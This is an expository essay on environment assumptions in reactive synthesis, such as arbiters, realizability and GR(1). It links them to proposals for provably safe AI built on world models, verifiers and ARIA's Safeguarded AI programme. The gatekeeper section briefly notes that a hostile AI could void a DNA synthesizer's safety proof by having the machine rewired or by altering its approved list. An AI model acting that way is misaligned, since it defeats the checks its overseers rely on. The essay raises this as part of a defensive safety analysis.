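# Environment assumptions in reactive synthesis as a precedent for AI safety guarantees that depend on a world model

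## Reactive synthesis and what it takes for granted about the environment

In reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science, an algorithm builds a controller from a logical description of what the controller must do. The controller comes with a mathematical proof that it meets the description, but the proof holds only if the controller's environment, meaning everything outside the controller that supplies its inputs, behaves as the description assumes. Some proposals for making advanced AI systems safe would rest on proofs of the same conditional kind, with a mathematical model of the world in place of the assumptions. Synthesis researchers have worked with such proofs for decades and have a good deal of experience with how the condition can go wrong.

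### Building a system instead of checking one

A reactive system interacts continuously with its environment. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* lists hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers as typical examples. A program that sorts a list reads its input, computes an answer and stops, but a circuit that shares a data bus among several processors has no final answer to produce and must behave correctly at every moment of a run that may never end.

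In verification, an engineer first designs a reactive system and a tool then checks the design against a formal specification. Synthesis produces the design from the specification alone. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, asked why anyone should verify at all if a tool can generate a program that is correct by construction. But such a program is correct only relative to its specification. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, stress that a synthesized system is only as good as the formulas it was synthesized from, and that whether those formulas are complete depends on what the designer had in mind, which no formal definition can capture.

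### Requests, grants and traces

The standard small example is an arbiter, a circuit that gives two clients access to one shared resource. Client 1 requests the resource by raising the signal r1, and client 2 by raising r2. The arbiter grants access with the signals g1 and g2. At each time step, every signal is either true or false. A trace is the infinite sequence of inputs and outputs in one run of the system.

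Specifications for such systems usually use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators about time to ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

- X p: p holds at the next step.
- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- G p: p holds now and at every later step.
- p W q ("weak until"): p holds at every step until q does, and if q never holds, p holds forever.
- GF p: from every step onward p still comes true at some point, so p holds infinitely often.

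Three formulas specify the arbiter:

- G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2): the two clients never have a grant at the same time (mutual exclusion).
- G(r1 → F g1): every request by client 1 eventually gets a grant.
- G(r2 → F g2): the same for client 2.

A possible trace begins like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that are true | r1, r2 | none | none | r2 | none | none |
| Outputs that are true | g1 | g2 | none | none | g2 | none |

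Both clients send a request at step 0. The arbiter grants client 1's request immediately, which satisfies r1 → F g1 because F includes the current step. Client 2 waits one step, so X g2 is true at step 0. Client 2 sends its second request at step 3 and receives the grant at step 4. Mutual exclusion holds at all six steps. We can't tell from six steps whether GF g1 holds.

The three formulas also allow a much simpler arbiter, which ignores the requests and alternates grants between client 1 and client 2 forever. A designer who wants to rule out unrequested grants has to specify that too. For example, the formula ¬g1 W r1 forbids any grant to client 1 before its first request.

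### Safety properties and liveness properties

Mutual exclusion and the response formulas fail in different ways, and the difference matters for assumptions too. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) gives the usual definition of a safety property: a formula φ is one if every trace that violates φ has some step i such that every other trace with the same beginning, up to step i, also violates φ. Mutual exclusion is a safety property because once g1 and g2 have been true together, nothing later can repair the run. The term is technical and has no direct connection with danger or AI safety. For example, an arbiter that never grants anything satisfies mutual exclusion.

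A formula φ is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a trace has some infinite continuation that satisfies φ. G(r1 → F g1) is an example. Even if a client has waited a million steps, the grant may still come at the next one, so no finite observation can refute the formula. G(r1 → (g1 ∨ X g1 ∨ XX g1)), which requires a grant within two steps of the request, is a safety property because a finite observation can reveal a missed deadline.

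Some properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. "Client 1 gets no grant until it asks, and it does ask at some point" combines the safety property ¬g1 W r1 with the liveness property F r1. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, showed that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

### Realizability

Whether any controller can satisfy a specification depends on which signals it controls, and the standard way to decide is to treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. In each round, the environment picks values for the inputs, and then the system, which has seen all inputs so far, picks values for the outputs. The game goes on forever and produces a trace, and the system wins if the trace satisfies the specification. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment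 does. If an LTL specification is realizable, some winning strategy needs only finite memory, so an algorithm can construct it as a finite-state machine, which is the synthesized controller.

Written as conditions on a specification φ, with x for an infinite sequence of inputs and f for a strategy that computes each output from the inputs so far:

- φ is satisfiable if there is some x and some sequence of outputs y such that the trace (x, y) satisfies φ.
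- φ is realizable if there is some f such that, for every x, the trace (x, f(x)) satisfies φ.

An extended arbiter that Kress-Gazit and Torfah use shows that a specification can be satisfiable but unrealizable. It adds a signal a, which the controller does not set, that is true when the resource is accessible. A fourth formula, G(¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2)), forbids grants while access is closed. The specification is satisfiable because a trace in which a, r1 and g1 are true at every step satisfies all four formulas. It is unrealizable because the environment can raise r1 at step 0, lower it for good, and keep a false throughout. The arbiter must then either violate the new formula by giving a grant or leave the request unanswered.

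*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) distinguishes closed systems from open ones. A closed system has no outside inputs, so a satisfiable specification is enough to build one. An open system takes inputs it cannot constrain, so its specification has to be realizable. Bloem and colleagues note in their 2011 paper that two early attempts to synthesize programs from temporal logic reduced synthesis to satisfiability, and so did not treat the environment as an adversary.

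Even the order of moves can determine whether the system can satisfy its specification. Suppose the output o must equal the input i at every step. The system can win by copying i if the environment moves first, but if the system moves first, the environment can choose the opposite value.

Treating the environment, here the bus, as hostile to the arbiter is a mathematical device. A strategy that wins against every sequence of inputs also wins against the one that occurs, so the designer doesn't need to predict it.

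### Ass → Gua

Against the arbiter with an access signal, the winning environment keeps access closed forever. A designer who thinks this unrealistic can exclude it with an assumption, GF a: access opens infinitely often. The specification becomes an implication. Write Ass for the assumptions, that is, the formal statements about how the environment behaves, and Gua for the guarantees, the formal statements of what the system must do. Synthesis then looks for a controller that satisfies

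Ass → Gua

on every trace. With GF a as Ass and the four formulas as Gua, such a controller is easy to find. It gives no grant while a is false. Whenever a is true, it serves client 1 and client 2 alternately. Mutual exclusion and the access rule hold on every trace. If a is true infinitely often, each client also gets infinitely many grants, so every request has a grant at or after it.

An implication is false in only one of four cases:

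| | Gua holds | Gua fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ass holds** | accepted | **error** |
| **Ass fails** | accepted | accepted |

In the arbiter's first case, access keeps reopening and every request is granted, so the assumption and the guarantees both hold. In the second, access keeps reopening but some request waits forever, so the arbiter is incorrect. The proof rules this case out. In the third, access closes for good at step 10 and no client makes a request after that, so the assumption fails but the guarantees happen to hold. In the fourth, access closes for good at step 10 and client 1 makes a request at step 11. The client waits forever, but the arbiter is still correct by the standard definition.

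In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) give the error cell in the same table a payoff of 0 and the other three cells a payoff of 1. They accept that satisfying the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold is a natural notion of correctness, but they call it a very incomplete notion of what anyone wants from a system. The problem is in the bottom row, where Ass fails. The implication is then true whatever the outputs are, so it accepts even a trace on which both clients hold grants at every step. Other researchers have therefore proposed tables that score the cells differently.

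The kind of assumption determines how much of this freedom a controller can use. GF a is a liveness property, so the arbiter can never be sure at any step that access will not reopen, and a winning strategy must keep behaving properly in case it does. A safety assumption, such as that the two clients never ask at the same moment, fails at a definite step. From then on the implication is true whatever the controller does.

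The result is a conditional guarantee: a proof that Gua holds whenever Ass holds. It says nothing about how likely Ass is to hold.

### From Church's problem to GR(1)

The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957 as a question about circuits. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in principle in 1969 using infinite games. Their specifications were formulas of monadic second-order logic, for which the algorithm's running time is not bounded by 2^n, 2^(2^n) or any fixed tower of such exponents. In 1974 Larry Stockmeyer wrote that any attempt to find an efficient algorithm for the central translation step was "foredoomed".

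Temporal logic lowered the complexity of synthesis, but it remained high. In *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, Pnueli and Rosner (1989) studied synthesis from LTL, treating the environment as a true adversary. Their method converts the formula into an automaton and then makes the automaton deterministic. Each step can cause an exponential blowup, so the running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Later algorithms could not avoid this in general, because the problem is complete for doubly exponential time. Checking a finished design against an LTL formula takes only singly exponential time. *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis* (2011) gives this gap as one reason why safety-critical design routinely used verification by then, while synthesis was still immature.

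The way forward was to allow fewer kinds of formula. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), whose core is an implication between things that happen infinitely often:

(GF p1 ∧ … ∧ GF pm) → (GF q1 ∧ … ∧ GF qn)

The p's describe the environment and the q's the system. Each side may also have initial conditions and safety constraints on how signals change from one step to the next. An algorithm can solve the resulting game in a number of symbolic steps proportional to m·n·N², where N is the number of states. This is polynomial in the size of the game, but the game grows exponentially with the number of signals, as *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) explains. GR(1) tools also use a slightly stricter form of implication than the one defined by the truth table, which matters when a system can make its own assumptions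 false.

Despite the restriction, *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language for GR(1), reports that the fragment covers most of the well-known patterns that people write in LTL. For example, the response formula G(r → F g) does not fit the GR(1) form directly, but a designer can express it by adding an auxiliary signal that is true while a request is outstanding and requiring that signal to be false infinitely often.

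A lift controller from the 2011 paper by Bloem and colleagues shows how guarantees differ from assumptions. The guarantees are that the lift starts on the first floor, moves at most one floor per step, never goes up unless someone has pressed a button, serves every request, and parks on the first floor when there is nothing to do. The assumptions are that no button is on at the start, and that a pressed button stays on until the lift has served its floor and then goes off. These assumptions are plausible, but they depend on the wiring. If a loose contact drops a call, the lift may well still behave sensibly, but the proof no longer covers that run.

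GR(1) brought synthesis to industrial designs. The best-known result is an arbiter for the AMBA AHB, a standard bus that connects components on a chip. Its 2007 specification had four assumptions and eleven guarantees, and the first synthesized arbiters handled up to three bus masters (the components that can request the bus). Later work raised this to sixteen, the most the standard allows. Other researchers have synthesized device drivers and robot controllers. Current work still separates assumptions from guarantees. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), on synthesized supervisors for robots, divides each into initial, safety and liveness parts, as GR(1) does.

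### Why assumptions are hard to avoid

The first arbiter above, without the access signal, needs no assumptions because it can meet its specification without reading its inputs. Few useful systems can do this. A robot can only deliver a parcel if doors open sometimes, and a device driver can only answer the operating system if the device responds. If a guarantee depends on something the environment supplies, "every environment behavior" includes one in which the environment never supplies it, so the specification is unrealizable. Chatterjee and colleagues observe that incomplete assumptions are a common reason for unrealizability.

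The designer can instead weaken the guarantee. For the arbiter with an access signal, Kress-Gazit and Torfah offer G(r1 → ((¬a ∨ g2) W g1)) and the same formula with the clients swapped. The first formula lets client 1's request stay open as long as access is closed or client 2 has the grant. These formulas are realizable without any assumption, but they are much weaker than they look. If access is always open and the arbiter serves client 2 at every step, client 1 waits forever and both formulas still hold. To cover the unusual case in which access closes for good, the designer has given up the guarantee of an eventual grant in ordinary conditions. Adding the assumption GF a preserves that guarantee whenever access keeps reopening, so designers understandably prefer it.

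So the assumptions accumulate, typically one at a time as the need arises, according to the 2014 paper by Bloem and colleagues. *Natural Synthesis*, a 2026 paper that compares large reasoning models with dedicated synthesis tools, treats a typical specification as a set of n assumptions and m guarantees. It splits the checking of a candidate system into m checks, one for each guarantee, and each check tests whether the system meets that guarantee whenever all n assumptions hold. A single false assumption can therefore make the proof of every guarantee inapplicable, including guarantees unrelated to that assumption.

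The synthesis game shows that GF a is sufficient for the arbiter to win. Whether access to the real resource will keep reopening for as long as the arbiter runs depends on hardware and other people's software, so someone has to establish it by means other than the game.

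## Proposals to guarantee AI behavior relative to a world model

One short formula about access was enough to specify how the arbiter's environment must behave. The environment of an AI system that drives a car or gives medical advice is harder to describe, because whether the system does harm depends on how pedestrians, patients and other software respond. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose describing such responses in a mathematical model of the world and proving AI systems safe relative to that model, a family of approaches they call guaranteed safe AI. Several of the seventeen authors work in formal methods, and the proposal borrows openly from that field.

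Proponents of these guarantees want proofs because tests can miss failures. They cite ChatGPT, which underwent months of detailed evaluation before its public release, but whose users found ways around its precautions within a day.

### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three components besides the AI itself:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. Given an output of the AI, it has to yield an answer about what would happen as a result.
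- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

Without a world model, an engineer can only specify how outputs must relate to inputs, for example that a medical assistant never recommends more than a certain dose. A requirement that no patient comes to harm is about outcomes, so it needs a model of how the dose affects patients.

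In Definition 3.1 of their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues count an AI system as guaranteed safe if these components give it a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This may be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, an asymptotic guarantee or something comparable.
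3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible it over-approximates them, which means that it errs on the side of allowing too many behaviors.

The second criterion allows a wide range of guarantees. A proof can show that a violation has zero probability relative to the model. An asymptotic guarantee may only mean that an estimate of the risk would converge if the program ran forever, which gives no bound after any finite time. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and think that a strong guarantee requires at least an 8, so their definition includes guarantees that they would not consider strong.

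No verifier can establish the third criterion, because a verifier works only within the model, and whether the model covers everything relevant also depends on the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" in the broad sense common in AI, to mean the most important requirements on a system's behavior. A safety specification therefore need not be a safety property. For example, it could require that an assistant eventually alert a doctor, which is a liveness property.

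### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the implementation |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator of the world |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from, say, the scientific literature |
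| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Neither Level 0 nor Level 5 uses a world model. The guarantee at Level 5 requires no assumptions, as with the arbiter that alternates its grants without reading its inputs. A system at Level 0 still depends on assumptions about the world, but nobody has written them down.

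One route to Level 2 is Bayesian inference. For each theory T of how the world works, a program computes P(T | D), the probability of T given the data D, instead of settling on one theory. This helps with a known weakness of trained models, which are often confidently wrong in new situations. Exact computation is intractable, so the proposals approximate P(T | D) with neural networks or by sampling. Another route is to have language models write the world model as a probabilistic program. People can read such a program, so experts could audit it and raise it to Level 3.

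Level 4 requires a proof that a simplified model allows everything the underlying physics allows. Dalrymple and colleagues call this very ambitious and expect it to take an immense amount of computation. They hope to reduce that amount by stacking approximations, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. They also place engineers' hand-built models for aircraft controllers at Level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since engineers do not normally prove that a model of an aircraft follows from fundamental physics.

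Even a perfect model of physical dynamics could not answer some questions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic to humans. The answer depends on what human cells are like, and learning that requires data because nobody can deduce it from the laws of physics alone.

A single system can mix levels of rigor in modeling. A developer might model a robot's sensors very rigorously and the people around the robot much less so.

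### The same guarantee in the terms of synthesis

One of the paper's worked examples is an AI system that translates programs from one language into another. Its world model consists of constraints on the programs' inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do, both of which a synthesis researcher would call assumptions.

The correspondence is exact whenever the world model is a set of allowed behaviors. Because nobody can predict people precisely, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling each person with a range of possible behaviors and requiring the verifier to check the safety specification against all of them. Let Ass be the statement that the model allows a trace, and let Gua be the safety specification. The verifier then proves that every trace of the AI system satisfies Ass → Gua. This is the same conditional guarantee as in synthesis, so Gua may be violated if people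 act outside the range.

If the world model is a probability distribution, the verifier instead proves a bound

P_M(Gua fails) ≤ δ

where P_M is the probability according to the model.

Neither result is yet about the real world. Write P for the real probabilities, which nobody knows exactly. If every trace satisfies Ass → Gua, then any trace that violates Gua also violates Ass, so

P(Gua fails) ≤ P(Ass fails).

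For the probabilistic model, the corresponding bound is

P(Gua fails) ≤ δ + d

where d is the largest difference between P_M and P over all possible events. Better proofs can reduce δ, even to zero. They do nothing to P(Ass fails) or to d, which depend on how well the model fits the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a run of n steps in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. An AI system proved to satisfy the specification relative to the model should then satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in ten thousand, this probability is about 90% over 1,000 steps and about 37% over 10,000. The formula requires ε to bound the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε only bounds the overall chance of an error at each step, the best lower bound is 1 − nε, which is zero at 10,000 steps.

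A synthesis algorithm constructs the controller, while guaranteed safe AI usually starts with an already trained AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly leave open how the AI is produced, and it may remain uninterpretable. The verifier checks either the AI system as a whole or its outputs. A failure is therefore less informative than in synthesis. A synthesis tool can report that no controller satisfies the specification, but when a verifier rejects one AI system, another might still pass. The difference is smaller if the AI keeps proposing outputs until the verifier accepts one, because the two are then jointly searching for behavior that satisfies Ass → Gua, as a synthesis algorithm does.

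A synthesis problem also normally has one list of assumptions, whereas the definition of guaranteed safe AI allows several world models at once. If the verifier has to approve the AI system under each of k models, the guarantee becomes

(Ass₁ ∨ … ∨ Assₖ) → Gua

which is stronger than a proof for any single model, because only one of the k models has to be right. Averaging over the models is much weaker. Suppose an AI system is certain to violate the specification under one model and never violates it under the others. If the bad model carries 1% of the weight, the system still meets a bound of 1%.

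In their example of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues give the main system and the backup system separate world models. The backup's model makes weaker assumptions about the road, and the backup has to satisfy only a smaller specification.

### A gatekeeper for a DNA synthesizer

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus and then hire a laboratory to make its DNA. They want safeguards at every stage, including DNA synthesis machines that do not run without a proof of safety. For this they propose provable contracts, secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before a physical action takes place.

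In a simple version, a gatekeeper lets the machine make only sequences on an approved list. A customer, or an AI system working for the customer, orders a sequence s. The gatekeeper looks for s in its stored copy of the list. If it finds s, it releases the order and the machine makes the molecule. Otherwise, it refuses the order.

Write L for the list that the regulator approved and D for the copy in the gatekeeper's memory. The signals order(s), release(s) and make(s) are true when a customer orders s, the gatekeeper releases s and the machine makes s. The guarantee, for every sequence s, is

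G(make(s) → s ∈ L)

or in words, the machine never makes a sequence that is not on the approved list.

In the terms of synthesis, the gatekeeper is the system, and everything else is its environment, including the synthesis machine. The gatekeeper controls only release(s). Without assumptions the guarantee is therefore unrealizable, because the environment could include a machine that makes whatever it likes. Two assumptions are enough:

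| | Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | G(make(s) → release(s)) | The machine makes a sequence only if the gatekeeper has released that same sequence |
| A2 | G(D = L) | The stored copy always matches the approved list |

To prove the guarantee, an engineer first verifies that the gatekeeper's program satisfies G(release(s) → s ∈ D), meaning it releases only what is in its copy, D. If the machine makes s, then by A1 the gatekeeper released s, so s is in D, and by A2 s is also in L.

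A regulator presumably cares about harm more than about lists. If H is the set of harmful sequences, the guarantee about outcomes is G(make(s) → s ∉ H), and it needs a third assumption:

| | Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | L ∩ H = ∅ | No sequence on the approved list is harmful |

The machine therefore never has to determine whether a molecule is toxic. People decide that when they approve a sequence, and A3 is the assumption that they decide correctly. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues count a similar device, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, among the tasks that need no complex specification or world model.

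A gatekeeper that refuses every order also satisfies both guarantees. A laboratory would therefore also want G((order(s) ∧ s ∈ L) → F make(s)), which means that the machine eventually makes every approved sequence that a customer orders. Guaranteeing this requires at least the further assumption that the machine does not stay out of service forever.

None of the assumptions restricts what customers may order, so the proof holds even if a hostile and very capable AI system chooses every order, just as the arbiter's proof holds for every pattern of requests. Tegmark and Omohundro see this as the main attraction of proofs. An AI system cannot prove a false theorem, however intelligent it becomes, and simple, cheap hardware can check the proofs it offers.

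But A1 and A2 do restrict what the AI system may do by other routes. If it gets someone to rewire the machine, A1 fails, and if it alters the stored list, A2 fails. Either failure voids the guarantee for the rest of the run. The proposals therefore rely heavily on protected hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors that erase their private cryptographic keys when they detect tampering.

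### Proofs and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The evidence can include tests, expert judgment and proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues call for "a positive safety case providing quantifiable guarantees" and accept both empirical and theoretical arguments in it. A formal guarantee can therefore be part of the evidence in a safety case.

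A proof and a safety case differ most in how they treat assumptions. A proof of Ass → Gua takes Ass as given, while a safety case for a real installation also has to argue that Ass is true. The gatekeeper's developer could present the proof along with the results of attempts to bypass the device (for A1), a record of who can change the stored list (for A2), and a description of how reviewers approve sequences (for A3). A program can check the proof, but people have to judge the rest, and a regulator could reasonably accept the proof and still reject the safety case.

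A safety case without a proof also depends on assumptions about the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, which suggests a low failure rate under the same conditions. If other drivers later get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that estimate may no longer hold.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

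Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a programme on these ideas that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024. The original plan was to show that AI could bring real economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers.

ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In late 2025 it cancelled the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to a single organization for machine-learning research. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA cancelled it because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities the programme needed would soon arrive anyway.

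Nora Ammann later took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical advisor. In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the programme's thesis, that the £18 million had gone to tools for modeling and proof. She also wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and that the programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

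By late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page, listed a budget of £59 million and cybersecurity as the main application. ARIA had dropped a planned call for projects in which AI would control physical processes, although earlier projects of this kind were to run to completion. It was spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. On the programme's funding page, ARIA invites more teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team then attacks each verified system.

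ARIA's stated reason for the change is the urgency of AI-enabled cyberattacks, and Dalrymple adds that feedback comes faster in information technology. The assumptions behind a piece of security software are probably also easier to write down than a model of patients or a power grid, though ARIA does not give this as a reason. Modeling a physical process can take a lot of work. In one of the earlier projects, a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 industry professionals and built a library of mathematical models of the industry's processes.

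The theory projects in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme still pursue the wider ambition. According to the programme's page on funded projects, more than twenty teams are working on languages for world models, specifications and certificates. A certificate is meant to show that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification", which is a conditional guarantee in the sense used here.

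As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. People will have to audit these carefully, so the programme also funds tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Even a correct proof may be hard to use outside the organization that produced it. A regulator who receives one from a vendor needs good reason to believe it is about the system the vendor actually runs.

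### World models that a system learns for itself

Many AI systems already use world models learned from data, mostly to plan or to practice in simulation. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 163 works on the safety of such models and warn against inferring safety from predictive accuracy. One reason is that a planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it tends to pick actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. A model can also be good enough for its task but lack information that matters for safety. For example, a model that predicts rewards may not distinguish between two situations that differ in whether an action is dangerous. An auditor would struggle to find such omissions at Level 1, where the world model is a trained black box.

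*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes combining learning with reactive synthesis. An agent would learn to act while learning a world model simple enough for a verifier to analyze. The verifier would report whether the agent's behavior satisfies the specification in the model and how closely the model matches the real environment. In the notation above, it would estimate d as well as bound δ. Delgrange describes the match between model and environment as a contract that the agent must continually maintain. One method he wants to extend, safe policy improvement, keeps a set of models that fit the data and accepts a change in behavior only if it is an improvement under all of them.

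This is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges obstacles. Current estimates of how far a model is from reality often assume that the distribution of the agent's data stays the same or that the agent has already explored every state. Neither assumption holds for long as the agent learns. He imagines a delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse and then discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and the robot has hardly ever been there.

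## Unrealizable specifications and assumptions added to make a proof possible

The warehouse robot's model was wrong about the shortcut because the robot had hardly any data from there. A designer may also deliberately leave part of the world out of a model because no proof succeeds with that part included. In synthesis, the temptation to do this arises when a specification is unrealizable, and designers usually respond by adding another assumption about the environment.

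A specification φ is unrealizable if for every strategy f of the system there is an input sequence x such that the trace (x, f(x)) violates φ. In the synthesis game for an LTL specification, one of the two players always has a winning strategy, so if the system has none, the environment has one. This is called a counter-strategy. It picks each input in response to the system's behavior so far, and a single counter-strategy defeats every possible system. Synthesis tools can compute one and show it to the designer to explain why the specification is unrealizable.

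### A request that the environment can cancel

While specifying real hardware, Chatterjee and colleagues produced several unrealizable specifications. They reduced one that was particularly difficult to analyze to three signals. The environment controls req and cancel, the system controls grant, and there are two requirements:

- G(req → XF grant): after every request there is a grant, at the next step or later.
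- G((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant): a step with a cancel or a grant is never followed by a grant at the next step.

The environment wins by sending a request at step 0 and keeping cancel high forever. The system then needs a grant at step 1 or later to meet the first requirement, but any such grant violates the second. The specification is still satisfiable, for example by a trace with no requests or grants.

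An assumption ψ is sufficient for φ if ψ → φ is realizable. Chatterjee and colleagues consider these candidates, among others:

| Assumption | What the environment has to do | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬cancel | Never cancel | Yes |
| GF ¬cancel | Lower cancel infinitely often | Yes |
| G(req → F ¬cancel) | Lower cancel at the same step as each request, or later | No |
| G(req → XF ¬cancel) | Lower cancel at some step after each request | Yes |
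| G(req → XF(¬cancel ∨ grant)) | The same, unless a grant comes first | Yes |

The first candidate, G ¬cancel, makes the proof easy but the product useless, because a system synthesized under it ignores the cancel signal. If somebody cancels in the real installation, the circuit may issue a grant at the next step without invalidating the proof.

GF ¬cancel corresponds to the arbiter's assumption that access keeps reopening. It is stronger than the system requires, because the environment must keep lowering cancel even when no request is pending. If a machine goes out of service with cancel stuck high and no client waiting, the assumption fails even though this does no harm.

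G(req → F ¬cancel) ties the duty to requests and looks right, but it is too weak. Chatterjee and colleagues show this for a system that writes its output at each step before it reads the inputs. Suppose that the system gives no grant at step 0 and then reads a request with cancel low. It has to choose its output for step 1 before it knows what the environment will send at step 1. If it grants, the environment can continue like this:

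| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grant | low | high | low | low |
| req | high | high | low | low |
| cancel | low | low | high | high |

The assumption holds, because cancel was low at both requests and F includes the current step. The request at step 1 needs a grant at step 2 or later. But the grant at step 1 rules out a grant at step 2, and the cancel signal rules out all the steps after that. If the system holds back at step 1 instead, the environment raises cancel immediately:

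| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| grant | low | low | low |
| req | high | low | low |
| cancel | low | high | high |

The only request came while cancel was low, so the assumption holds again, and the request never gets its grant.

Both traces depend on the system writing its outputs before it reads its inputs. A system that read first would see the second request at step 1 and could wait until step 2 to answer both requests with a single grant. In the other trace, it would see the cancel signal at step 1 but could still grant at that step. It would still lose to an environment that repeats the request with cancel low until the system grants, and then keeps cancel high forever. The system loses because cancel might be low only at a step when grant is high, and it can't grant at the next step because it may not grant twice in a row.

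Adding one X repairs the assumption, giving G(req → XF ¬cancel). The system can then grant at the next step whenever a request is open and both cancel and grant are low. After a request at step i, cancel is low at some later step j. If no grant has answered the request by step j, the system can grant at j + 1.

The last candidate in the table is weaker still, since it stops restricting the environment once a request is answered. Chatterjee and colleagues also give a version that drops every restriction on the environment as soon as the system breaks the second requirement. They find it desirable because the environment should not have to satisfy any assumption after the system has broken its own rules.

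### There may be no weakest assumption

A designer has a good reason to look for the weakest sufficient assumption. If ψ implies ψ′, then ψ′ holds in every environment in which ψ holds, so it is at least as likely to be true. Unfortunately, there may be no single weakest one. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with a system that has one output and two inputs:

(out U in₁) ∨ (¬out U in₂)

Here p U q ("until") means that q comes true at some point and p holds at every step before that. The system has to hold its output high until in₁ arrives, or low until in₂ arrives. If the designer assumes F in₁, meaning that in₁ eventually arrives, the system can keep the output high. If she assumes F in₂, it can keep the output low. The weaker assumption F in₁ ∨ F in₂ is not sufficient, because the system has to choose an output at step 0 and the environment can then send only the input that the other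 choice required. There is therefore no single weakest sufficient assumption. It would have to be implied by both F in₁ and F in₂, and so by their disjunction, which is already too weak.

The designer therefore has to pick one, and nothing in the specification favors either. Whatever is connected to the system determines which of the two inputs arrives.

Logical weakness is also an imperfect measure of how little an assumption demands. In another of their examples, a high input must be followed by a high output one step later, and the output may never be high twice in a row. The natural assumption is that the input is never high twice in a row either. A logically weaker assumption also suffices: either the input is never high twice in a row, or at some point the output is high without a high input just before it. But this weaker assumption puts a new restriction on the system, which can never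 risk an unprompted output. One such output would make the assumption true for the whole run, and the environment could then send two high inputs in a row and win.

Chatterjee and colleagues compute assumptions from a graph of the synthesis game, where each edge is a possible move. Their algorithm first forbids every environment move after which the system could not win even with the environment's cooperation. This produces a safety assumption in time polynomial in the size of the graph. The algorithm then adds a liveness assumption by marking some of the remaining environment moves as fair. If play infinitely often reaches a position where a fair move is available, the environment must make that move infinitely often.

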